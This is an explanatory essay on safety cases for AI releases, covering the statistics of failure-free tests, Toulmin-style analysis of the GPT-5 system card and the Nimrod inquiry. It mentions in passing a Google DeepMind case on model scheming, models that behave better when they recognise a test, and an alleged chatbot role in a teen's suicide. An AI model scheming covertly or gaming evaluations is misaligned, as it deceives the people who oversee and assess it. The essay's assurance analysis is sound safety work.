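# Safety cases for releasing AI models when the probability of failure is unknown

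## Safety cases and missing failure probabilities

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, and in the last few years the companies that build the most capable AI models have started to write them too. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments about security, reliability and other properties.) The practice began in British nuclear regulation. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates it to the years after the 1957 accident at Windscale, and legislation made it compulsory for the industry in 1965. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety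 policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024.

A safety case informs a decision, usually whether to release or switch on the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The decision-maker presumes that the system is unsafe and asks whether the argument is good enough to overturn that presumption. A safety case has to reach a conclusion about an outcome and explain why the tests are relevant to it, so reporting that the standard tests were run is not enough.

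The decision-maker also needs to know the conditions under which the argument holds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot manufacturer that wants Google's Gemini model to write its product code. Google DeepMind had already published a case that scheming by its model (covertly pursuing aims of its own) could not cause severe harm, but that case covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. The manufacturer would be buying the model without that oversight, so the argument does not apply to its use.

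The use of safety cases has spread, but it is less clear that they improve safety. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) support them in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible and that there is no conclusive evidence that they are useful.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and has settled on a top claim, the one the release decision rests on. A very small safety case might look like this:

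- Claim: the chatbot gives a harmful answer to fewer than one request in a million.
  - Argument: every request is either ordinary use or a deliberate attack, so a limit that holds for both kinds holds overall.
    - Subclaim A: the rate is below one in a million for ordinary requests.
      - Argument: requests in the trial were a fair sample of what users will send after release.
        - Evidence: the trial's log of requests and harmful answers.
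    - Subclaim B: the rate is below one in a million for deliberate attacks.
      - Argument: the hired attackers were at least as skilled and persistent as real ones will be.
        - Evidence: the attackers' results.

The labels come from Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard. The main alternative is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, in which a claim is a "goal", an argument a "strategy" and evidence a "solution". Both are normally drawn as diagrams, and Rushby finds them much alike apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, which run up from evidence to claim in CAE and down from goal to support in GSN. CAE users tend to write more about why each step is justified, while GSN users put more weight on the overall structure. Some of the people who devised these structured cases drew on the philosopher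 Stephen Toulmin, who had divided arguments into six elements in the 1950s.

The argument nodes are easy to leave out, since a claim with a test report under it looks finished. Feakins and colleagues found an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on the evidence, with no reasoning between them. In the chatbot tree, deleting the argument under subclaim A would remove the words "a fair sample", which the argument mostly depends on. A reviewer who doubts that the sample is fair can attach the doubt to the node as a "defeater", to be answered or knowingly accepted.

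### Two different numbers

The "one in a million" in the top claim is a failure probability, the chance that the system causes a specified harm over a specified amount of use. Confidence is a separate number for how sure anyone should be that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that a safety case should provide both. An aircraft case might put the chance of a critical failure below one in a billion per hour, and the assessors might be 95% confident of that, meaning that they expect to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty. Assessors could also, without contradiction, be only 60% confident that a failure probability is tiny.

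People confuse a claimed failure rate with the confidence in that claim partly because the same evidence determines both. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider a protection system that has answered 4,602 test demands without a failure. If the tests match real use and no failure was missed, that record supports 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It also supports 95% confidence in a rate below one in 1,500, but only about 37% confidence in a rate below one in 10,000. An assessor who wants more confidence from the same record can therefore make a weaker claim.

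British regulators did roughly this with the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The design called for protection software that would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators accepted the weaker figure. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody stated how confident the assessors were in it, or how confident they needed to be.

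Leaving the confidence out can hide most of the risk. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who will say only this much: with confidence 1 − x, the failure probability is below y. What is the chance that the system fails on the next demand? In the worst case the system fails at rate y if the assessor is right and fails every time if the assessor is wrong, which gives

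(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If an assessor has 95% confidence (x = 0.05) in a claimed failure probability of one in a million (y = 0.000001), the overall probability of failure comes out at about 5%, and the claimed figure has almost no effect on the result. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a system that falls short of its claim fails every time, which is rarely true. But even if the assessor's 5% of doubt is assigned a failure rate of only one in 1,000, the overall chance of failure is about fifty in a million, roughly fifty times the claimed figure.

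### Calibration

A stated confidence is useful to a decision-maker only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 90% confidence, for example, turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this easily by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 90% chance of rain.

The confidence placed in a single claim can't be checked against a success rate, because the claim is either true or false. If it proves true, that is compatible with having held it at 60%, 90% or 99.9%. A claim about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is even harder to check, because nobody finds out whether it was true. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective for an AI safety case, which is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths should stay below one in ten million per year. If the system runs for a year without such an event, the claim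 that it meets this objective could still be wrong by a factor of 100,000, because a system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one would also get through the year 99 times out of 100.

Reviewers can check how reliable an assessor is by looking at their record on hundreds of probability estimates for questions that resolved within months. Anyone who relies on that record to support a claim about catastrophe is assuming that skill on ordinary questions carries over to extraordinary ones, and the safety case should state that assumption as a separate claim.

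### What a clean test record is worth

For harms that testers can look for directly, a simple piece of statistics connects the number of tests to the failure probability they can support. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that n trials produce no failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

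(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. Any higher rate would have given a run without failures less than a one in twenty chance. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. If none of thirty-odd patients died, the death rate could still be nearly 10%.

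To support "fewer than one harmful answer in a million", the chatbot company therefore needs about three million trials without a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same bound to published sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to one widely used set of 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest set in Kaur's review, with 2,100 prompts, can lower that limit only to one in 701. One in a million is not an especially strict target for a popular chatbot. It means about one harmful answer a day at a million requests a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and about a thousand a day at a billion requests.

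This holds only if the trials are independent and representative, and tests of AI models are often neither. Prompt writers work from templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies. Under the standard correction, given by Kaur, 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among the answers reduce the information to about 29% of what the same number of independent prompts would provide. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to around 2%.

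Representativeness is the harder condition to meet. Kaur compared two common sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real requests to chatbots and found the test prompts roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The comparison is a little unfair because attack prompts are supposed to differ from everyday use, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it also breaks the condition, and adding more prompts will not fix that. A test record with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless there is some reason to think that the tests resemble real use.

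The same arithmetic applies to aviation. Supporting a claim of one critical failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers can make such claims only because they also know how the components work and can check the design against its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby note that nobody yet has comparable knowledge of how a large AI model works, which leaves developers with testing from the outside, which yields very low confidence. Feakins and colleagues add that AI safety cases rely on tests of the finished model and neglect the decisions made while building it. The failure rate that such a case can support is limited to the 3/n bound from testing.

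### Why a probability may be unobtainable

Someone who says they cannot give a probability of failure may mean that there are no failures to count, that the experts have no steady or informed opinion, or that the question has no definite answer. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others.

When there are too few failures to count and the harm is something a test can produce, such as a harmful answer, the obvious remedy is to run more trials. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of one in 1,000, and 300,000 to support one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to have written it. This gives usable estimates of how often rare harmful answers occur, from a small fraction of the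 samples that plain repetition would need. The method still requires a harm that an automatic judge can recognise in the text of an answer, and neither approach works for a catastrophe that unfolds in the world over months.

In that case, there are two more modest options. The developer can put a second safeguard behind the model and claim less for the model itself, as at Sizewell. Or the assessors can state what they believed before testing and combine it with the failure-free test record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this over quoting a 95% limit, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can mislead when someone uses it in a later decision. The advice is sound when the assessors have real prior knowledge, but for a new kind of AI model the prior comes largely from expert opinion, which may be no better supported than the failure probability it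 is meant to supply.

Experts are the usual fallback when a failure probability is unknown. There is a long literature on eliciting probabilities from them through structured questioning, but the results can be discouraging. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 safety specialists a description of a safety-critical system, then more information on request, then a chance to discuss it together. Three of them gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100, but their remaining doubt was enough to raise their average estimate to one in 100. Bishop and colleagues report that it is hard to get an expert to give even one or two claims with a confidence level for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability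 for a whole safety case. It still calculates confidence, on the ground that comparisons between cases or between parts of a case would be useful.

The way to improve expert estimates depends on whether the experts are inconsistent or uninformed. If the same person gives 2% on Monday and 10% on Thursday, it can help to fix the wording of the question, collect independent answers before discussion, average over several people, and have the experts practice on questions with known answers. If the experts have nothing to base an estimate on, averaging will produce a steadier number without adding any knowledge. Only new evidence helps then, and until it arrives, experts report what they know more accurately by giving a wide range or declining to answer.

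Vagueness can look like expert disagreement, because two people who understand "severe harm" differently will give different probabilities even when they agree about the model. Barrett and colleagues ran into this in the Google DeepMind case. The case did not set a threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers had to assume one, more than a billion dollars of damage. Part of the argument also relied on the model lacking "basic situational awareness", roughly knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The case did not define this term precisely enough to settle which test results would count against the claim, which leaves testers free to interpret their results in whichever way suits them. A top claim that includes a number can also be vague. The chatbot company's "fewer than one request in a million" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which answers are harmful.

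More trials and better elicitation do not help when a safety claim leaves failure undefined. Testers can only count failures once they know what a failure is, so the remedy is to rewrite the claim before testing starts to name the harm, the users, the period and the safeguards in place.

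## Toulmin's scheme applied to the claims in model cards

Even a precisely worded claim needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. Much of the vocabulary that engineers use for that connection comes from *The Uses of Argument*, which Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin wanted to persuade other philosophers that formal logic is a poor model for most real arguments, because those arguments allow for exceptions. He divided an argument into six parts instead of the premises and conclusion that logicians use.

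*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out Toulmin's standard example in full. Someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what the claim is based on, the speaker gives the data, which is that Harry was born in Bermuda. When the challenger asks how that supports the claim, the speaker gives a warrant, the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker can cite the nationality statutes, which are its backing. Because the rule holds only "generally", the claim needs a qualifier, so Harry is *presumably* a British subject. The rebuttal lists the exceptions: both of Harry's parents were aliens, or he has become an American citizen.

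People often leave the warrant out, and readers then have to supply it. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, points out that there is seldom only one right way to do this, because a wide rule and a narrow one can license the same step. Hitchcock recommends asking whether any rule that would license the step is well established, instead of guessing which one the author had in mind. Hitchcock also tried to tell data from warrants in 50 arguments picked at random from the books in a university library, and had difficulty with only one, although some critics had objected that the two are impossible to tell apart in practice.

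### A hospital's claim about drug allergies

Suppose a hospital wants to release a language model that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. If a letter omits a drug allergy, the doctor may prescribe something dangerous. The hospital claims that the model seldom makes this mistake. Its argument could run as follows:

- Claim: among patients with a recorded drug allergy, the model omits the allergy from fewer than one draft in 100.
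- Data: pharmacists checked 1,000 drafts for past patients with a recorded allergy and found two omissions.
- Warrant: a drafting tool's error rate on a hospital's past patients is generally close to its error rate on future ones.
- Backing: three earlier drafting tools at this hospital made mistakes about as often in daily use as they had in trials.
- Qualifier: probably.
- Rebuttal: unless the hospital changes how it records allergies, or the supplier changes the model.

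"Seldom" belongs in the claim rather than the qualifier because it describes a failure rate, and the hospital has replaced it with a number. The qualifier is "probably", which expresses the hospital's confidence in that claim.

A frequency can serve as a qualifier when the claim is about a single case. In another of Toulmin's examples, Petersen is a Swede and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Similarly, if the hospital's claim is true, a doctor who opens one letter about a patient with an allergy can be 99% sure that it includes the allergy. The hospital can't use that 99% as its confidence in the claim itself, because that confidence depends on how good the trial was.

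Each of the likely objections attacks a different part of the argument:

| Objection | Part it attacks |
|---|---|
| The pharmacists checked the drafts against the allergy field, but some allergies appear only in old letters. | Data |
| Past patients' records were complete when the model read them. On the day of discharge they often are not. | Warrant |
| The earlier tools filled in templates, so they are a poor guide to a language model. | Backing |
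| Three earlier tools are too few to justify "probably". | Qualifier |
| The hospital has switched to a new records system since the trial. | Rebuttal: one of the exceptions has occurred |
| One omission in 100 is too many. | Claim |

Sorting the objections this way is useful because each calls for different work. The pharmacists can recheck a sample of drafts against the old letters. The hospital needs a trial on current patients to address incomplete records on the day of discharge, because testing another 1,000 past patients would not address them. No test can answer the last objection. If the hospital sends 20,000 such letters a year, its claim allows almost 200 omissions, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

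The new records system takes away the reason for believing the claim, but it doesn't show that the model now omits more allergies. An audit that found 30 omissions in 1,000 letters would show that the claim is false, or very probably false. The philosopher John Pollock later called the first kind of objection "undercutting" and the second "rebutting". Toulmin used "rebuttal" loosely enough to cover both, and Verheij found five things that a rebuttal in Toulmin's scheme could attack. The hospital should repeat the trial if the objection undercuts the claim and withdraw the model if it rebuts the claim.

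Toulmin distinguished between data that support a claim and the absence of an exception to it. In his example, Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens only protects that presumption, and would be no reason to think him British if he had been born in Peru. Likewise, a developer can rule out many exceptions and still have very little evidence that its model is safe.

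### The claims in the GPT-5 system card

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents describing what a machine-learning model is for and how it performed in tests. AI companies now mostly publish system cards, which also cover the product built around the model. The documents have grown from one page for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to about 60 for its GPT-5 in August 2025 and more than 200 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They contain many claims about safety, but the companies do not set these claims out as arguments.

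In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) manually extracted 74 claims from the GPT-5 system card. Two annotators, one from AI safety and one from machine learning, collected every statement about what the system can or cannot do and every statement about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They reviewed the results with a third expert, in safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings. From each claim, they inferred the requirement it seemed intended to meet, which gave 22 requirements, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair". For two of these, they drew diagrams based on Toulmin's scheme, in which evidence supports a strategy and the strategy supports a conclusion.

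Of the 74 claims, 29 concern the model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, while only one concerns fairness and one concerns the handling of different languages. OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional dependency among users, but the annotators found no evidence in the card to support the corresponding requirement. A lawsuit filed the same month alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

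The fairness diagram has three boxes. The conclusion is that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy is "Benchmarking model biases", and the evidence is a score on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. OpenAI did not define fairness. The strategy box names an activity and contains no warrant, though the diagram looks complete without one. The warrant would have to be something like "a model that scores well on BBQ treats people fairly", which is easy to doubt once it is written down. Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that BBQ needed extra questions to capture social biases specific to Korea.

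The diagram for chemical and biological weapons is much larger, and drawing it revealed a difference that is hard to see in the card's combined section on the two subjects. The biological half rests on safeguards and three further lines of argument about how much the model would help someone, while the chemical half rests on the same safeguards and a single assessment against a threshold. Half the evidence in the diagram is about the safeguards, so a good objection to them would weaken both halves. Some of the backing is also missing. For instance, OpenAI mentions 12 independent experts with doctorates in connection with one test, without identifying them or explaining why.

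Some of the vagueness may come from the annotators, who wrote the requirements themselves. One requirement is that GPT-5 should maximise its capabilities for self-improvement within a defined scope. This looks like a misreading, because OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a capability that could be dangerous. Counting claims is also a crude measure of support, because one good experiment can provide more support than 29 weak ones. The analysis covered only one card, although the group reports similar findings from earlier work on the cards for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemma 3N.

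*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) separately supports the finding about fairness. It drew on sources including ten model cards and three earlier studies, and identified 43 ethical requirements that model cards could address. Developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability, and tended to neglect fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

### What the safety-case notations kept

The diagrams of the GPT-5 card have no place for a qualifier or a rebuttal. The two main safety-case notations, GSN and CAE, also derive from Toulmin's scheme and omit roughly the same parts.

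The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) acknowledges that Toulmin heavily influenced the early development of GSN. His warrant became a "strategy" and his backing a "justification", but authors may leave both out. Rushby warns that when they do, readers may fill the gap with different reasons. CAE is stricter, and authors are expected to explain each step from subclaims to a claim.

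Neither notation has a standard slot for the qualifier. In GSN, an author who draws two subgoals under a goal asserts that their truth is "sufficient to establish" the goal, so every step, read literally, carries the qualifier "certainly". Yet *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim more or less probable but doesn't prove it.

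GSN kept Toulmin's rebuttal in negated form, as an assumption. Where Toulmin would write "unless the hospital changes how it records allergies", a GSN author writes "assumption: the hospital records allergies as it did during the trial". The two are logically close, but they encourage different behaviour. A rebuttal names an event that someone could watch for, while an assumption in GSN is a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported and that a reader can easily pass over.

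The 2021 version of GSN restored something closer to a rebuttal. A reviewer can now draw a dashed arrow from a piece of counter-evidence to any part of the argument, and cross out that part if the challenge succeeds. The same version added a small black square that authors can place on a link to show that a separate argument justifies confidence in it. The square is GSN's closest equivalent to a qualifier, although it doesn't express a degree of confidence.

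Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and engineers should instead change how they work, stopping after each level of the argument to look for challenges to it. That would bring rebuttals back without new symbols, but it would help less with the qualifier. Hawkins gives the example of an infusion pump that is "adequately safe for routine use", and describes "adequately safe" as qualifying the claim. But the phrase states how safe the pump is, like "seldom" in the hospital's claim, and doesn't state how sure anyone is that the pump meets that standard.

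Rushby considers Toulmin's influence on safety cases unfortunate. In ordinary logic, a reviewer can check whether a conclusion follows without knowing anything about the subject, and Toulmin gave that up. Rushby would make every step from subclaims to a claim deductive, so that the claim must be true if the subclaims are. All the doubt would then be about whether the evidence supports the lowest subclaims. If a safety case does contain weaker steps, Rushby wants them marked with qualifiers.

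This approach is attractive because reviewers can check each step separately. For the hospital, though, it would mean turning every possible exception into a subclaim, covering the records system, the model, the staff, the mix of patients and anything else that might make the trial a poor guide. Nobody can be certain that such a list is complete. Rushby accepts this, and argues that committing to a definite list gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

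### Chains of "probably"

If a safety case did include qualifiers, it would need rules for what they do. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* (2026), supply some. They write a single step in this form:

Grounds, so (qualifier) claim, since warrant, on account of backing, except when rebuttal.

"Grounds" is Toulmin's later word for data. The qualifiers come from a list of 12, running from "necessarily" to "or so it seems", in a textbook that Toulmin co-wrote. In this logic, "necessarily" and "certainly" mark a step as deductive, and a deductive step has no rebuttal. The other ten, including "very likely" and "maybe", all have the same effect. They mark the step as defeasible, which means that the claim stands until somebody defeats the argument for it.

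The exception stated in a rebuttal has no effect until someone gives a second argument that it holds. That argument counts against the step with the exception attached and against every longer argument that contains the step. Bex and Prakken illustrate this with Petersen. The rule about Swedes is inferred from a survey in which fewer than 2% were Roman Catholics, and the inference has an exception for biased samples. Someone who shows that the sample was biased defeats the conclusion about Petersen without knowing anything about him. Others can restore the conclusion by defeating the argument for bias.

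Bex and Prakken allow no direct attacks on grounds, because Toulmin did not discuss any. Before a critic could raise the complaint about allergies in old letters, the hospital would first have to argue that the pharmacists found two omissions, so presumably there were two, unless some allergies appear outside the allergy field. The critic can then argue that some do.

An exception has no effect unless someone argues for it. This suits a courtroom, where each side has a motive to find the other's weak points, better than a release decision, where the decision-maker is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe. For example, if nobody at the hospital checks whether the records system has changed, the argument for releasing the model stands.

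Bex and Prakken's treatment of chained arguments is more troubling, because the combined argument takes its qualifier from the last step alone. Suppose the hospital adds a second step, arguing that because the model probably omits fewer than one allergy in 100, the new letters will probably cause less harm than the ones doctors used to write. Under Bex and Prakken's definitions, the combined argument includes the grounds of both steps and can be attacked at either. But a "maybe" followed by a "very likely" comes out as "very likely", and ten steps of "probably" come out as "probably". Bex and Prakken leave the relation between qualifiers and the strength of an argument to future work.

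Numbers show what goes wrong. Let the first claim have a probability of 0.8, and let the second have a probability of 0.8 if the first is true. The chance that both are true is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The second claim could also be true when the first is false. The model might omit two allergies in 100 and still do better than the doctors. If q is the probability of the second claim in that case, its overall probability is

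0.64 + 0.2q,

which lies somewhere between 0.64 and 0.84. To get back to 0.8, q would have to be 0.8 as well. But then the second claim would be equally likely whether or not the first was true, and the hospital would have had no reason to include the first step.

If "probably" means a probability of 0.8, the argument no longer guarantees it after two steps, when the figure is 0.64. If it means "more likely than not", 0.64 is enough, and so is the 0.51 that remains after a third step of the same strength, but a fourth lowers the figure to 0.41. Two steps can be too many even under this weaker definition, since two probabilities of 0.51 multiply to only 0.26. These figures are minimums, because they ignore the chance that the conclusion is true for some other reason. Still, to guarantee 0.8 after ten steps, each step would need a probability of about 0.98. "Probably" may therefore not apply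 to the top claim of a long safety case, even if it applies to every step.

### How large is the doubt?

Engineers have devised several ways of carrying such numbers through a whole safety case, but these methods need numbers to start from, and Toulmin's scheme does not provide any. It helps a reviewer find the part of the argument that a doubt concerns, but not decide whether the doubt is worth 1% or 40%. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, offers a useful test: a qualifier should reflect specific exceptions, not politely soften the claim. That would catch a "probably" that isn't based on any exceptions, but a list of exceptions doesn't show how likely they are.

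Rushby argues that nobody can measure the doubt in an inductive step. Any reasonable such step would become deductive if its author added some missing assumption. If the author knew anything about that assumption, leaving it out would be irresponsible. So the author must know nothing about it, and cannot estimate how likely it is to be false.

This goes too far, because people can often measure how frequently a rule fails without knowing why. The survey of Swedes, for example, shows how many are exceptions to the rule, and nobody needs to know what made them Catholics. The hospital could do the same with its warrant. If it had introduced 200 drafting tools and 180 had performed as well in daily use as in their trials, it could give the warrant a probability of about 0.9, even if it could not explain why the other 20 had done worse. The size of the doubt would then come from the backing.

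The hospital's actual backing is that the warrant held for all three tools. A warrant that failed 63% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of holding three times in a row, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three for clean test records. The hospital might reasonably write "probably" based on its staff's general experience, but the three tools add little support for that word.

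AI developers could build up this kind of backing for some of their warrants. They release models often, and users start trying to get round the safeguards straight away, so a developer could count how often safeguards that withstood expert attackers before release also withstood the public afterwards. It could not do the same for a warrant that links test results to the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. A developer that calls such a risk "very low" in a published report is therefore relying on judgement.

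## The Nimrod aircraft and the bias towards arguing that a system is safe

The people who make that judgement usually work for an organisation that wants to use the system, and their task is to show that it is safe. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, is a well-documented example of this going badly wrong. On 2 September 2006, 18 months after the Ministry of Defence finished the safety case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

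Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created this hazard in stages, fitting one hot-air duct in about 1969, connecting another to it in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, by then the manufacturer, responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

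### How the Nimrod safety case was made

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, in which it decided whether the outstanding risks were acceptable. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

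BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap; hazard H73, a fire started by the hot ducts, was in both. For many open hazards, BAE had written little more than that further work was required. The review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

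Anyone who read BAE's reports carefully could have found this out. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and signed off the work without reading the reports properly. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial handover meeting and later signed without reading any of the reports. The project team then worked through the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, one of the hot ducts ruptured on another Nimrod. The review thought this should have been a "wake up call".

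Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That argument was weak because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so most of those 30 years provided no evidence about it. The assumption also shaped the work on the safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's description of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe and did little new analysis.

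Bias was one of several causes. If BAE knew how many hazards were open and kept quiet about it, its managers were not fooling themselves about that. Better reasoning also doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't read the report. The ministry was trying to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20%, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same review, describes safety as having "slipped off the top of the agenda". Still, the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway helps explain why so few people were alarmed, because someone who believes that will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

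### What a one-sided search is worth

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. A team that has to show that a system is safe can stop once it has some evidence for every claim, whereas a search for ways the system could fail has no obvious stopping point. Each fault the team finds also adds work and delays the release.

A made-up example shows how much the direction of the search matters. Suppose that 90% of aircraft of some type are safe, and that a safe aircraft always gets a favourable safety case. One team looks hard for faults and would catch 80% of the unsafe aircraft. If that team writes a favourable case, the probability that the aircraft is safe rises to

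0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98.

Another team looks mainly for support and would catch only 20% of the unsafe ones. After a favourable case from that team, the probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92.

If a team would have written a favourable case whatever it found, the probability stays at 0.90, however long the team worked. All three documents could look the same, so to judge how much confidence one deserves, a reader has to ask how the team searched for problems and what would have made it reach the opposite conclusion. *Probative Blindness* describes organisations that never ask this. Their beliefs about safety diverge from reality while skilled engineers put great effort into safety work, and some of that work hides problems.

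### Leveson's criticism and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, drew most attention for its remark that some industries that had adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* questioned this claim. The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling is dangerous to begin with, and Britain required safety cases for it only after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

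Leveson's argument about bias is better. According to a summary sent to a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014, Leveson considers most published safety cases incorrect and blames confirmation bias. Reviewers are prone to it too, because they start from an argument built to persuade them. Leveson also thinks it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to judge every argument on its merits, and would rather have them enforce specific rules drawn from past accidents and experience.

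Other engineers on the list disagreed. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, asked in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* whether anyone would start one without expecting the system to turn out safe. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in *NYTimes* (2014) why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* points out that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of a systematic bias.

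These replies come from experienced people, but people who share a bias will find it hard to notice. Ladkin's comparison may only mean that the problem extends beyond safety cases. White is right that an author can expect a favourable conclusion and still search honestly, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also expected one and did not search honestly.

Leveson's alternative has a good record in aviation. The guidelines for aircraft software list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. When Rushby wrote in 2015, nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though some had come from faulty requirements. But Rushby warns that such guidelines are based on earlier systems and may miss the hazards of new ones. This limits their usefulness for AI, where regulators have little experience on which to base rules.

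Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is real. Rushby treats it as one of the two main problems in evaluating safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of safety cases but find this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without the bias. Partly to counter the bias, Hawkins recommends pausing to look for challenges, which authors can record as defeaters.

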